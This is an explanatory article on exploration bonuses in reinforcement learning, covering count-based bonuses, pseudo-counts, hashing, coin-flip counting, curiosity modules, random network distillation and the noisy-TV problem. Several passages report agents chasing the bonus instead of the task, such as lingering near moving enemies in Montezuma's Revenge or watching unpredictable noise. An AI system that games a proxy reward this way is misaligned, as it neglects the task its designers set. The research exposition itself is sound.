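# Exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning: when they help the task and when they pull the agent away from it

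## What is an exploration bonus, and why add one to the task reward?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error from numerical rewards. An exploration bonus is an extra reward that the training system gives the agent for reaching a situation that is new or hard to predict. Designers add it because the task reward often arrives too rarely to learn from. Researchers also call the task reward "extrinsic" and the bonus "intrinsic". Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define extrinsic rewards as external incentives directly related to the task, and say intrinsic rewards are often not tied to any specific task. This lets one bonus serve many different tasks, but it also causes most of the problems with bonuses.

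### The basic vocabulary

The standard model divides time into steps. At each step the environment is in some state (for example, the position of every piece on a board), the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent chooses actions using its policy, a rule that gives each state either an action or a probability for each action. Many tasks come in episodes, which run from a starting state to an end such as a win, a death or a time limit.

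The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, usually with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the agent becomes more farsighted as γ approaches 1 (Yuan, 2022, *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*). A value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows a given policy. A related function, usually written Q, gives the expected return if the agent first takes a particular action in that state and then follows the policy. The goal of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

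At the start, the agent does not know where the rewards are. It makes poor decisions if it visits only a small part of the environment, because it never sees the alternatives, but if it keeps exploring unfamiliar parts, it gives up rewards it already knows how to get. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this exploration–exploitation trade-off as a crucial open problem in the field.

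The most common exploration method is ε-greedy, in which the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random. In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) call this kind of method "dithering" and object that it wastes effort by continuing to sample actions already known to be bad.

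### Why random actions fail when rewards are sparse

The most natural way to specify a task is often to give the agent a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. Such a reward is sparse, meaning that almost every step earns 0, so the agent rarely gets feedback on whether it is doing well. Yu and colleagues describe one remedy, rewarding the agent according to its distance from the goal, but the designer then needs a measure of distance that reflects real progress. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit can be badly misleading.

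A chain of choices shows how hard it can be to find a sparse reward by chance. At each link, one action moves the agent a link further and the other sends it back to the start and ends the attempt. The only reward comes after 20 correct choices in a row. An agent that acts at random succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Half of its attempts end at the first choice, and only about one in a thousand gets past the tenth. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) shows that for a chain of N states, the expected number of failed episodes before the first success is 2^(N−1) − 1, which roughly doubles with each added state. Twenty choices make 21 states, so the expected number of failures here is 1,048,575.

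Tuning ε does not help, because until the agent first finds the reward, it has no experience that favours one action over another. *Langevin DQN* (2020) shows formally that, in a similar task, an agent that starts with uninformative value estimates acts uniformly at random before its first success, whatever ε is. In practice, ε-greedy can do worse than uniformly random actions. *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gave several methods 5,000 episodes each on chains of binary choices. Purely random actions solved a chain of length 11, roughly as expected since 2¹¹ is 2,048, while ε-greedy got no further than length 8. It randomises less often, and the rest of the time it follows a neural network's untrained estimates, which favour actions arbitrarily.

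The exponential wait applies to tasks in which success at one step gives the agent little information about what to do at the next. In the experiments of *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks*, ε-greedy learned nothing, even on the shortest chain, when the correct action varied at random from link to link. When the correct action was the same at every link, ε-greedy solved the task, because a neural network easily generalises to "always go right".

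### What the bonus adds

The basic recipe is a sum. At each step the agent trains on

total reward = task reward + β × bonus,

where β, the bonus weight, sets how much novelty counts. *MIMEx* (2023) writes the formula in this form and points out a practical attraction: the recipe changes only the reward, so the designer can build and train the part that computes the bonus separately from the policy. The quantity that the agent now maximises, the expected discounted sum of task reward plus β times the bonus, is the mixed objective. Some authors write it as a weighted average instead. In the version that Yu and colleagues give, the bonus has weight λ and the task reward has weight 1 − λ. For λ below 1 that is the same thing up to a constant factor, with β = λ/(1 − λ), and a constant factor does not change which policy is best.

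Some bonuses measure novelty by how often the agent has visited a state, others by how badly a model predicts what the agent sees. For the chain, it is enough to suppose that the agent receives a bonus of β the first time it reaches a state, and that it expects any untried action to earn this bonus. Suppose that in its first episode it guesses correctly at the first two links and wrongly at the third. It has now learned the first two links, and it has learned that one of the two actions at the third leads back to the start, which earns no bonus. In the next episode it returns to the third link and takes the other action. The agent fails at most once per link, so it reaches the reward after at most 20 failed episodes, and 10 on average. Even an agent that forgot its failed guesses and chose at random at the first unsolved link each time would fail only about 20 times, provided it could retrace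 the links it had already passed.

This agent is idealised, and one that learns through a neural network takes far longer because it has to work the bonus into its value estimates gradually. Cutting exploration time from exponential to linear is still the main argument for bonuses. Osband and colleagues find the same gap in an example they call deep-sea exploration. The agent moves through an N × N grid, and only an unbroken run of N moves to the right reaches a chest, which holds either treasure or a bomb. Random actions need 2^N episodes on average to reach it, while an agent that assumes treasure until it sees otherwise needs at most N. For N = 50, random actions need about 1.1 quadrillion episodes (the paper's "quintillion" is too high) and the optimistic agent needs at most 50. Bonuses rest on the same principle, optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means the agent treats what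 it has not seen as if it were valuable.

The bonus has to count toward the return, not just influence the next action. In the deep-sea example, each move to the right carries a small penalty. An agent that explores only when it will learn something from the next step stops moving right once it knows what both actions do in the starting square, so it never finds the chest. When the bonus is part of the reward, the value function propagates it back to earlier states. With γ = 0.99, a bonus collected on the tenth action is still worth about 91% of its full value at the start, which is enough to get the agent through nine steps from which it learns nothing.

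### Trained on the sum, judged on the task

Any β above zero works for the idealised agent in the chain, because novelty lies only in the direction of the reward and nothing competes with the bonus until the agent finds the reward. Few tasks meet both conditions. Training optimises the sum of the task reward and the bonus, but the designer will judge the finished agent on the task reward alone. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) states that this mixed objective is biased for any non-zero β, so the policy that maximises it is not necessarily the best one for the task.

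*Drift* is behaviour that serves the bonus at the expense of the task. It takes two forms that are easy to confuse. Distraction occurs during training, when the agent spends time on novelty that leads nowhere and learns the task later than it could have. Bias in the final policy remains however long training lasts, because the policy with the highest total of task reward and bonus differs from the one with the highest task reward. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of both. Persistent bonuses can keep the agent exploring parts of the environment it already understands, which delays its arrival at high rewards, and a persistent change to the reward may keep the trained policy from being optimal.

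An exploration bonus can keep distracting the agent from the task after the novelty has worn off. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) traces this to the value estimates. After the agent receives a large bonus in one part of the environment, its value estimate for going there stays high even after the bonus has shrunk, until enough further visits bring the estimate down. Lowering the bonus weight β does not fix this at once, because the change affects only future rewards.

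An exploration bonus biases the final policy only if the agent can keep finding novelty more or less endlessly. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* gives the example of an agent that keeps walking around a room to see it from every angle. Each angle gives a new image and so a new bonus, even though the agent already knows everything about the room that matters for its task.

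In principle, training for longer or letting the bonus fade to nothing can distinguish distraction from a biased objective, because distraction should then disappear. In practice, training stops when the budget runs out, and an agent that is still distracted is just as useless as one with a biased objective. The two problems need different remedies. A better schedule for β can fix distraction, but if the bonus never fades and β stays fixed, more training only brings the agent closer to the wrong policy.

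Neither form of drift is inevitable. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) analyses a task in which the agent has to reproduce a dictated sequence of tokens. The agent can collect more bonus by getting more tokens right, and the paper proves that for every β ≥ 0 the best policies for the sum of task reward and bonus are exactly the best policies for the task. With sparse reward, this requires a high enough discount factor, above 0.9 for sequences of ten tokens; the experiments used 0.99. The chain has the same structure. However, a large bonus does not guarantee even good exploration. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) construct a small environment where maximising any of several common bonuses means passing up the most informative experience.

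The right bonus weight depends on the task. *PC-MLP* (2021) tested different weights on several control problems. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and the agent is penalized for using the motor. Without enough exploration, the agent learned to avoid the penalty by staying near where it started, and a weight of 1 was too weak to change that. On tasks with frequent rewards, a weight of 0.1 worked better than no bonus, but a weight of 1 was so strong that the agent neglected the task to explore.

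### The usual test environments

Much of the evidence comes from old video games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) gave researchers a common interface to hundreds of games for the Atari 2600 console. The agent sees the screen, and its task reward is the increase in score. The console has 1,024 bits of memory, so a game could in theory have 2¹⁰²⁴ states (*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, 2017), far too many to enumerate. Agents are usually trained for 200 million frames.

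In many of these games, random actions soon score points, but in a hard-exploration game they almost never do. The standard example is *Montezuma's Revenge*. To leave the first room, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and then go back to open one of two doors. The game has three levels of 24 rooms each, and a player may take thousands of actions before scoring. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, trained the same learning algorithm on it with and without a bonus. After 50 million frames, the agent without the bonus had seen two rooms, while the agent with it had seen 15 and averaged 2,461 points, at a time when most published agents scored close to zero. This result also depended on a modification to how the algorithm learned its values. Without that modification, the agent with the bonus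 still explored far more, but its performance soon collapsed.

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* names *James Bond*, a game from the same suite, as one where bonuses hurt. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues class it as easy to explore without a bonus. But bonuses don't always hurt in easy games. In their own experiments with a second learning algorithm, the bonus raised the average *James Bond* score from 424 to 1,024. Whether a bonus hurts evidently depends on the bonus and the learning algorithm as well as on the game.

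The other recurring test bed is MiniGrid, which Farama, the organisation behind the library, describes as a collection of two-dimensional grid worlds with goals to reach and objects such as doors, keys and boxes. The agent sees only part of the grid. Most of these environments generate a new layout for every episode (*Rank the Episodes*, 2021), so the agent cannot memorise a route, and it may learn nothing about the next episode by visiting a place that is new in this one. Each environment has its own step limit, which is higher for larger grids and, according to *BabyAI* (2018), for longer instructions.

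The task reward in MiniGrid is zero unless the agent succeeds within the step limit. On success, it is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps), as *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains. An agent that reaches the goal in half the allowed steps earns 0.55, and one that reaches it on the last step earns 0.1. Detours in search of novelty therefore lower the reward, even when the agent eventually reaches the goal.

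## How do count-based bonuses work, and how fast do they fade?

The idealised agent in the chain earned a bonus only on its first visit to each state. That was enough because each action always had the same result, so the agent needed to try it only once. When outcomes are partly random, the agent learns little from one try, so a count-based bonus fades gradually instead of disappearing after the first visit. The standard bonus after n visits is 1/√n, which is multiplied by a coefficient β and added to the task reward.

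### Why the square root

Suppose an agent faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. For each machine, it calculates a range that very probably contains the true average, then plays the machine whose range reaches highest. This strategy is called optimism in the face of uncertainty, because the agent treats each machine's average as if it were at the top of its range. The chosen machine is close to the best available if its range is narrow, and playing it teaches the agent something useful if its range is wide.

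Hoeffding's inequality gives the width of the range. For n independent rewards between 0 and 1, the observed average lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, this margin of error is about 1.36/√n, or 0.136 after 100 plays and 0.0136 after 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many plays. A bonus of β/√n shrinks at the same rate as the margin of error it is meant to cover.

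Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, extended this rule from slot machines to full reinforcement learning. Their algorithm is called MBIE-EB, for model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus. The agent keeps a table of how often it has taken each action in each state, what reward followed on average, and how often each next state followed. From the table it calculates optimistic values by solving

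Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′) + β/√n(s,a).

Here R̂ is the average observed reward, T̂ is the observed frequency of each next state s′, and n(s,a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. The sum is over next states, and the maximum is over the actions available in each. Without the last term, this is the standard equation for the value of acting optimally, applied to the agent's estimates.

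The table below shows how quickly β/√n fades, next to a bonus that fades as 1/n.

| Visits | β/√n | β/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | β | β |
| 100 | 0.1β | 0.01β |
| 10,000 | 0.01β | 0.0001β |

The square-root bonus, with weight β, drops below a fixed reward r after (β/r)² visits. If β is 1 and the reward is 0.01, that takes 10,000 visits. If β is 0.1, it takes 100.

A 1/n bonus stops influencing the agent much sooner, but it shrinks faster than the error in the agent's estimates. After 100 unlucky tries, an agent may still underestimate a good action by about 0.1, while the bonus has fallen to 0.01β. The agent may then never try the action again. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng (2009) that no bonus bounded by β/n can support the kind of guarantee that MBIE-EB has, whatever the value of β. However, *VDSC* (2024) cites evidence that a 1/n bonus can speed up learning in practice,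 and describes the right scale for the bonus as an unresolved question in deep reinforcement learning, where the agent learns through a neural network.

### What the guarantee covers

Strehl and Littman prove that if β is large enough, the optimistic values are very unlikely ever to fall below the true optimal ones. They then consider the policy the agent follows, which is the one that looks best under those values. If that policy is not close to optimal, its value must be inflated, which can only happen if it is likely to reach actions the agent has rarely tried. The agent then soon tries them, and the inflation shrinks. Because there are finitely many actions and each needs only a limited number of visits, the agent can make this kind of mistake only a limited number of times.

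The designer picks a margin ε (unrelated to the ε in ε-greedy) and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the return of the agent's policy is within ε of the best possible on all but a limited number of steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit is |S|²|A| / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶) for |S| states and |A| actions. The theorem does not limit when these exceptions occur, because the agent may take a very long time to reach some part of the environment and will still have to learn how to act there. It also assumes finite sets of states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and an agent that solves its equation again whenever its estimates change.

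The proof also has to bound the bias that the bonus leaves in the final policy. In the version that Strehl and Littman analyse, the agent stops counting after m visits to a state–action pair, so the bonus never falls below β/√m. They make m large enough that this leftover bonus adds at most ε/4 to the return, even if the agent collects it at every step forever. This keeps the remaining bias within the error that the proof allows.

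These numbers are far from what a designer would use. One of Strehl and Littman's test tasks, RiverSwim, has six states in a row and two actions. Swimming downstream always works and leads to a reward of 5. Swimming upstream usually fails to move the agent forward, but reaching the upstream end leads to a reward of 10,000. With their discount factor of 0.95 and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives about 4.6 trillion steps, yet MBIE-EB found the large reward in experiments of 5,000 steps.

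It did so with a much smaller β than the theorem requires. With rewards rescaled to a maximum of 1, the best β in a broad search was 0.4. The theorem's formula gives about 50 for δ = 0.1, even with m at only 1,000, far too small for the proof. With a β of 50, the bonus for an action would exceed the largest possible reward until the agent had tried that action 2,500 times in the same state. At most two of RiverSwim's 12 state–action pairs could have reached that many visits by the end of the experiment.

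This gap is typical. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) observes that algorithms with this type of guarantee often over-explore and earn little reward for a long time. Researchers who tested these algorithms mostly tuned the parameters until the algorithms worked, so the guarantee no longer applied. Rao and Whiteson, who proposed a rival algorithm called V-MAX, list the need for careful tuning as a weakness of interval estimation. The theory supports the shape of the bonus, but the designer still has to find β by experiment.

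### Pseudo-counts: getting a count from a probability

Exact counts don't work for images. Two Atari screens that differ in one pixel are different states, so the agent rarely sees the same state twice. A table of counts would give almost every screen the full bonus throughout training.

Bellemare and colleagues replace the table with a density model, which assigns a probability to each possible image based on the images it has already processed. A new image that resembles many earlier ones gets a higher probability than one that resembles none. They estimate an image's count from how much its probability rises when the model trains on it once more. The rise is large if the image has appeared twice before and very small if it has appeared 2,000 times.

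Let ρ be the probability of the image before the extra observation and ρ′ the probability after it. If the model worked by exact counting, with N sightings of this image among n images in total, then

ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1).

Bellemare and colleagues impose these equations on any density model and solve for N, which they call the pseudo-count. Substituting n = N/ρ into the equation for ρ′ gives ρ′(N/ρ + 1) = N + 1, and rearranging gives

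N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If ρ = 2/100 and ρ′ = 3/101, then 1 − ρ′ is 98/101 and ρ′ − ρ is 98/10,100, so N = 0.02 × 100 = 2, which is correct for an image that made up 2 of 100 observations. If the probability had risen only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count would have been about 196, and the bonus would have been 0.07 instead of 0.71. The formula works only if the model's probability for an image rises after training on it. If the probability doesn't change, the pseudo-count is infinite and the bonus is zero. If it falls, the pseudo-count is negative and meaningless.

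Bellemare and colleagues tested the method on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent alternated between waiting at the bottom and walking up, for 250,000 frames each. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. It also rose slightly while the chicken was waiting, because the screen looks partly the same whether the chicken is at the top or the bottom.

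However, the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, which by the end were about 140,000 for the starting position and 1,285 for the top. If a pseudo-count is 1% of the true count, the bonus is ten times as large as it would be with the true count, and it takes 100 times as many visits to fall to a given level. A β that suits one density model may therefore be badly wrong for another.

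### When the density model keeps learning

How fast the bonus fades also depends on how the density model learns. A simple model might move its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards each new observation. If α shrinks as 1/n, the model reproduces exact counting. If α stays fixed, the formula gives a pseudo-count of ρ(1 − α)/α, which stops growing once ρ settles. For an image that makes up 2% of the agent's experience, with α = 0.001, the pseudo-count stays at about 20 and the bonus at 0.22, even after millions of sightings.

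In *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) computed pseudo-counts with PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel of an image from the pixels before it. The theory of pseudo-counts calls for a model that trains on each image exactly once, in order, with a decaying learning rate, but neural networks usually train better on randomly mixed batches. Ostrovski and colleagues trained theirs in order but found a constant learning rate more robust than a decaying one.

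They therefore added the fading by hand. They took the rise in log-probability, log ρ′ − log ρ, set it to zero if it was negative, and multiplied it by 0.1/√n, where n is the number of training steps so far, before converting it into a pseudo-count. This factor shrinks the rise equally for familiar and unfamiliar images. If the rise is small and constant, the bonus falls only in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), so a tenfold drop takes 10,000 times as many steps.

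Some bonuses did persist. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent kept returning to one side of a room that held no reward, because the view there still earned a bonus. Ostrovski and colleagues regard such places as useful milestones that the agent learns to find again, but they could also be a distraction if the way to the next reward doesn't lead through them.

A bonus can also fade before the agent has learned from it. MBIE-EB recalculates all its values when its table changes, so a bonus affects every earlier decision at once. In a standard deep learning agent, the effect of a bonus spreads back one step at a time. Bellemare and colleagues therefore had to modify their learning algorithm to mix in the return that the agent actually collected over the rest of the episode, which carries a distant bonus back in a single update. Ostrovski and colleagues tested the bonus and the modified update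 separately and found that on the hardest games neither achieved much alone, but together they produced rapid progress.

### Counting codes instead of images

Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, returned to exact counting, but they counted short codes instead of images. Their basic method, SimHash, turns each state into k bits:

φ(s) = sgn(A g(s)).

Here g(s) is the state written as a list of numbers, A is a matrix of random numbers with k rows, and sgn keeps only the sign of each result, so each bit records which side of a random plane the state lies on. A table counts how often each code has come up, and the bonus is one over the square root of that count. Unlike MBIE-EB, the method counts states without regard to the action taken. Counting state–action pairs brought no consistent improvement.

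Similar states tend to share a code. The chance that a random plane separates two states is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. If two states are 1.8 degrees apart, each bit of their codes has a 1% chance of differing. They have an 85% chance of sharing a 16-bit code, an 8% chance of sharing a 256-bit code and a 0.6% chance of sharing a 512-bit code. The designer can therefore control how coarse the counting is through the code length, k.

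Similar pixels don't always mean similar situations, so Tang and colleagues also tried learned codes. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and rounded the compressed version to bits. Because the network keeps changing during training, it can start giving a familiar image a different code. The count for that image then restarts, and the bonus comes back.

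### Flipping coins to count visits

*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) estimates counts without a density model or a table. Each time the agent visits a state, the training system flips a fair coin and stores the state with a label of +1 or −1. A neural network, called the coin-flip network, learns to predict the label from the state. Because the labels are random, the network minimizes squared error by outputting the average label each state has received.

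The square of that average can be used to estimate the visit count. After one visit, the average is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. After two visits, the labels are equally likely to agree, giving a square of 1, or cancel, giving 0, so the expected square is 1/2. For n visits with labels x₁ to xₙ, the square of the average is 1/n² times the sum of all products xᵢxⱼ. When i and j differ, the two coin flips are independent and the product averages zero. The n products of a label with itself all equal 1, so the expected square is n/n² = 1/n. Its square root, 1/√n, is the standard count-based bonus.

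With one coin per visit, the typical error in the estimate of 1/n after 100 visits is about 140% of the true value. Lobel and colleagues used 20 coins per visit and averaged the squares, which reduces the error to about 31%. They also show that no other random label with mean 0 and variance 1 gives a less noisy estimate than a coin flip.

The network's output tends to be near zero for states it has not trained on, which would imply an enormous count and no bonus where the agent needs one. To prevent this, Lobel and colleagues add the output of a second, fixed random network, scaled so that an unfamiliar state starts with a count of about 1. Training gradually cancels this addition. They also train more often on states that seem rare, because common states would otherwise dominate the training.

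Lobel and colleagues tested how well the method counts in a 42 × 42 grid world where the agent sees only an image but the experimenters know its true position. After 100,000 steps, they compared three bonuses with the true value of 1/√n. The coin-flip bonus followed it closely. The PixelCNN bonus had the wrong scale and was about the same for states visited once as for states visited 25 times, although the correct values are 1 and 0.2. The third bonus, random network distillation (RND), is the error of a network that learns to copy a fixed random one. On average it tracked the true counts better than PixelCNN, but it scattered much more widely than the coin-flip bonus and fell faster than 1/√n at high counts. The coin-flip network was also the most accurate in a second test, on a simulated taxi task.

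On the original grid world, where actions always have the same effect, the coin-flip agent performed only about as well as the RND agent, despite its accurate counts. It outperformed the RND agent when the experimenters replaced more of the agent's actions with random ones. Lobel and colleagues had expected this, because the square root in the bonus is there to deal with randomness. Without randomness, a bonus that lingers for thousands of visits helps much less.

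The coin-flip network also has to keep old states in memory. If a familiar state is removed, the network can lose the count for that state, which then looks new when the agent returns. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, Lobel and colleagues stored 20 million states and reserved 160 gigabytes of memory, ten times as much as for their other experiments. With a quarter of that storage, the method still worked, though somewhat less well.

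### What counts as the same state

Every method in this section has to decide, openly or not, which states share a count. That decision determines both what the agent treats as new and how fast the bonus fades. If 100 states share one count and the agent visits each of them 100 times, the count is 10,000 and the bonus is 0.01β, where separate counts would give 0.1β. A state that the agent has never seen may then earn almost nothing because its neighbours are familiar. This helps if the neighbours really are alike, but it hides a discovery if they are not. (Episodic counts also reset at the start of every episode, which is a separate choice.)

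Tang and colleagues measured the effect by changing the length of the SimHash code in two Atari games. They lowered β for longer codes to keep the average bonus about the same.

| Code length | *Frostbite* score | *Venture* score |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2,869 | 121 |
| 16 bits | 3,326 | 0 |
| 64 bits | 4,029 | 218 |
| 128 bits | 3,932 | 142 |
| 256 bits | 4,683 | 263 |
| 512 bits | 1,117 | 306 |

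With 16 bits there are only 65,536 codes, so states that differ in important ways share a code. With 512 bits, trivial details of the *Frostbite* screen made every state look new, and the agent did worse than with no bonus at all. The same length gave the best score in *Venture*, so no single length suits every game. Tang and colleagues also warn that finer codes keep counts low and bonuses high, so the bonus can overwhelm the task reward unless β is reduced. In a separate *Frostbite* test, where the agent read the console's memory instead of the screen, 256-bit codes with a β of 0.2 raised the average score from 397 to 7,849, while a β of 1.6 gave a score of 374.

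The choice of details in the code also matters. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, Tang and colleagues built a code by hand from the room number, the agent's approximate position and a few other facts in the console's memory. The agent averaged 5,661 points after 1,000 training iterations. When they added the positions of the enemies in the first two rooms, the score fell to 1,672. Each enemy movement produced a new code, so the agent could collect bonuses by watching from a distance instead of moving on to other rooms. Replacing the real enemy positions with random numbers raised the score to 3,112, which surprised Tang and colleagues. A possible explanation is that random numbers make states look new whatever the agent does, so it no longer earns extra bonuses by staying where the enemies are.

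## How do prediction-error bonuses work, and why can noise keep them high?

A prediction-error bonus is the size of a model's prediction error at each step, so it doesn't require visit counts. The model learns from the agent's experience and usually makes smaller errors on situations that resemble its training data. The error therefore tends to be large in new places and to shrink as the agent returns to them. But a prediction can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to novelty, and the agent can then keep collecting the bonus in a place it already knows well.

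### Predicting the next state

The most obvious thing to predict is the result of the agent's own action. Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Deep Predictive Models*, trained a dynamics model, a network that takes the current state and the agent's action and predicts the next state. When they had it predict Atari screens pixel by pixel, the bonus came out nearly the same at most time steps, so it gave the agent no direction. They therefore compressed each screen with an autoencoder and predicted the compressed version. If σ(s) is the compressed state, M the model and s′ the next state, the error is

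e = ‖σ(s′) − M(σ(s), a)‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the actual and predicted numbers. They divide this by the largest error so far, to keep the scale steady, and then by the time step t multiplied by a constant C:

bonus = e / (e_max × t × C).

In *Bowling*, an agent without the bonus settled into knocking down six pins per frame. With the bonus, the model soon learned to predict that outcome, so repeating it earned little extra reward and the agent tried other release points.

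Dividing by t makes the bonus fade whether or not the model improves. This limits the damage from errors that never go away, but it also shrinks the bonus for real discoveries. If the agent first reaches a state at step 1,000,000, the bonus is a hundredth of what the same error would have produced at step 10,000. Early bonuses are also not very informative, because the model starts out predicting roughly that nothing will change, which gives similar errors for most states and actions. Stadie and colleagues found that the model became better at identifying new states only after about five rounds of 50,000 observations.

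### Predicting only what matters to the agent

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No practical model can predict where each leaf will be, so the error in predicting pixels stays high and the agent has a reason to keep watching. They want the bonus to cover only things the agent controls and things that can affect the agent, such as a car driven by someone else.

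Their intrinsic curiosity module has three parts, which all learn while the agent acts. An encoder turns each state into a list of 288 numbers, called its features and written φ(s). An inverse model takes the features of two successive states and predicts which action the agent took between them. A forward model takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features, φ̂(s′). The bonus is proportional to the forward model's error:

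bonus = ½‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖².

The inverse model shapes the features. Through it, the encoder is trained to record whatever helps identify the action, and the position of the leaves doesn't help. The forward model alone could not shape the features this way, because an encoder that gave every state the same features would make prediction trivially easy. In training, the inverse model's error is weighted 0.8 and the forward model's 0.2.

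Pathak and colleagues tested the curiosity module in a 3D maze of nine rooms, where the shortest route to the goal took 270 steps. They replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The agent with the module still scored perfectly, while an agent with a pixel-prediction bonus did much worse, although it had solved the same task without noise. No agent given random numbers as the bonus reached the goal, so an arbitrary extra reward is not enough.

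Inverse-model features can leave out too much. Another driver's car may matter a great deal to the agent, but the encoder isn't trained to record it unless it helps to identify the agent's last action. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note this weakness in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, where they trained agents on forward-model error alone, with no task reward, in 54 environments and compared several kinds of features. Raw pixels did badly everywhere. Agents using inverse-model features outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and those using features from a network with fixed random weights did so in 70%. Random features can also miss important information, but they never change, so the forward model has a stable target. Learned features keep shifting, which can make a familiar state hard to predict again.

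A bonus that falls as it should can also leave the agent with little to learn from. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with the bonus as its only reward, then moved it to the third level. Its average score, based on the distance it covered, was 319 without further training and 98 after further training there. The agent could not get past a difficult point and had already learned to predict everything leading up to it. With almost no bonus left, its policy slowly deteriorated.

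### Four causes of error, and the two that RND removes

Burda, Edwards and colleagues, in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four causes of prediction error:

- Too little data: the model has trained on few similar examples.
- Randomness: the same situation can lead to different outcomes.
- A weak model: it lacks the necessary information, or it is too simple to fit the pattern.
- Failed training: the network could make good predictions, but training has not found the right weights.

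The designer wants to reward only the error that comes from too little data. Researchers call the uncertainty behind this error epistemic, or reducible, because more experience removes it. Uncertainty from randomness is aleatoric, or irreducible. Suppose an agent can flip a fair coin, with tails recorded as 0 and heads as 1. The best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 on every flip, however long the model trains. A count-based bonus of 1/√n for the same action would fall to 0.001 after a million flips.

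Training can fail because the network forgets. When it trains on new rooms, it can lose some of its accuracy on old ones. The prediction error then rises in places the agent has visited many times, and the bonus rises with it.

Random network distillation (RND) avoids two of these causes by changing what the model has to predict. It uses two networks that both take the agent's current observation x as input. The target network, f, has random weights that never change, and it turns x into a list of numbers. The predictor network, f̂, trains on the agent's observations to produce the same numbers. The bonus is the remaining difference:

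bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The numbers have no meaning in themselves. They are useful because the predictor can match them only after training on similar observations.

Because the target network is fixed, each observation has exactly one right answer, so the prediction problem has no randomness. The designer can also avoid the problem of a weak model by giving the predictor at least as much capacity as the target, so that some setting of its weights would copy the target perfectly. In the coin example, the predictor learns the right output for the heads picture and for the tails picture, and the bonus for flipping the coin falls to zero. A dynamics model would still make errors, because it has to predict which picture comes next.

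Training can still fail and keep the error high, for example when the predictor forgets what it has learned. The opposite risk is that the predictor learns to copy the target on every possible input, so that new states earn no bonus. Burda and colleagues checked for this with images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on mixtures of zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of images fixed, and measured the error on new images of the other digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose, so the predictor did not learn to copy the target on other digits just from the zeros. They take this as evidence that standard training methods don't generalise too far.

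Noise can still affect RND, because the images can be random even though the correct output for each one is fixed. Each time the agent looks at a screen of white noise, it sees an image the predictor has never trained on, so the bonus falls only as far as the predictor can generalise from earlier noise.

### The noisy-TV experiment

In the noisy-TV problem, the standard thought experiment about this failure, an agent keeps watching a television that shows unpredictable images because its prediction error never falls. If the bonus is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, then even with a perfect model the average bonus equals the outcome's entropy, a measure of how random it is. The agent therefore earns most where the environment is most random. The same thing happens without true randomness if the agent can't see what determines the outcome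 or the model can't learn the pattern.

Burda and colleagues did not see this problem in any of the games in their large-scale study, so they built a 3D maze of nine rooms to produce it. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal, and reaching the goal gave a task reward of 1. At each step, the agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. With the task reward alone, it did not find the goal in any trial. With a forward-model bonus added, agents typically learned to reach the goal every time.

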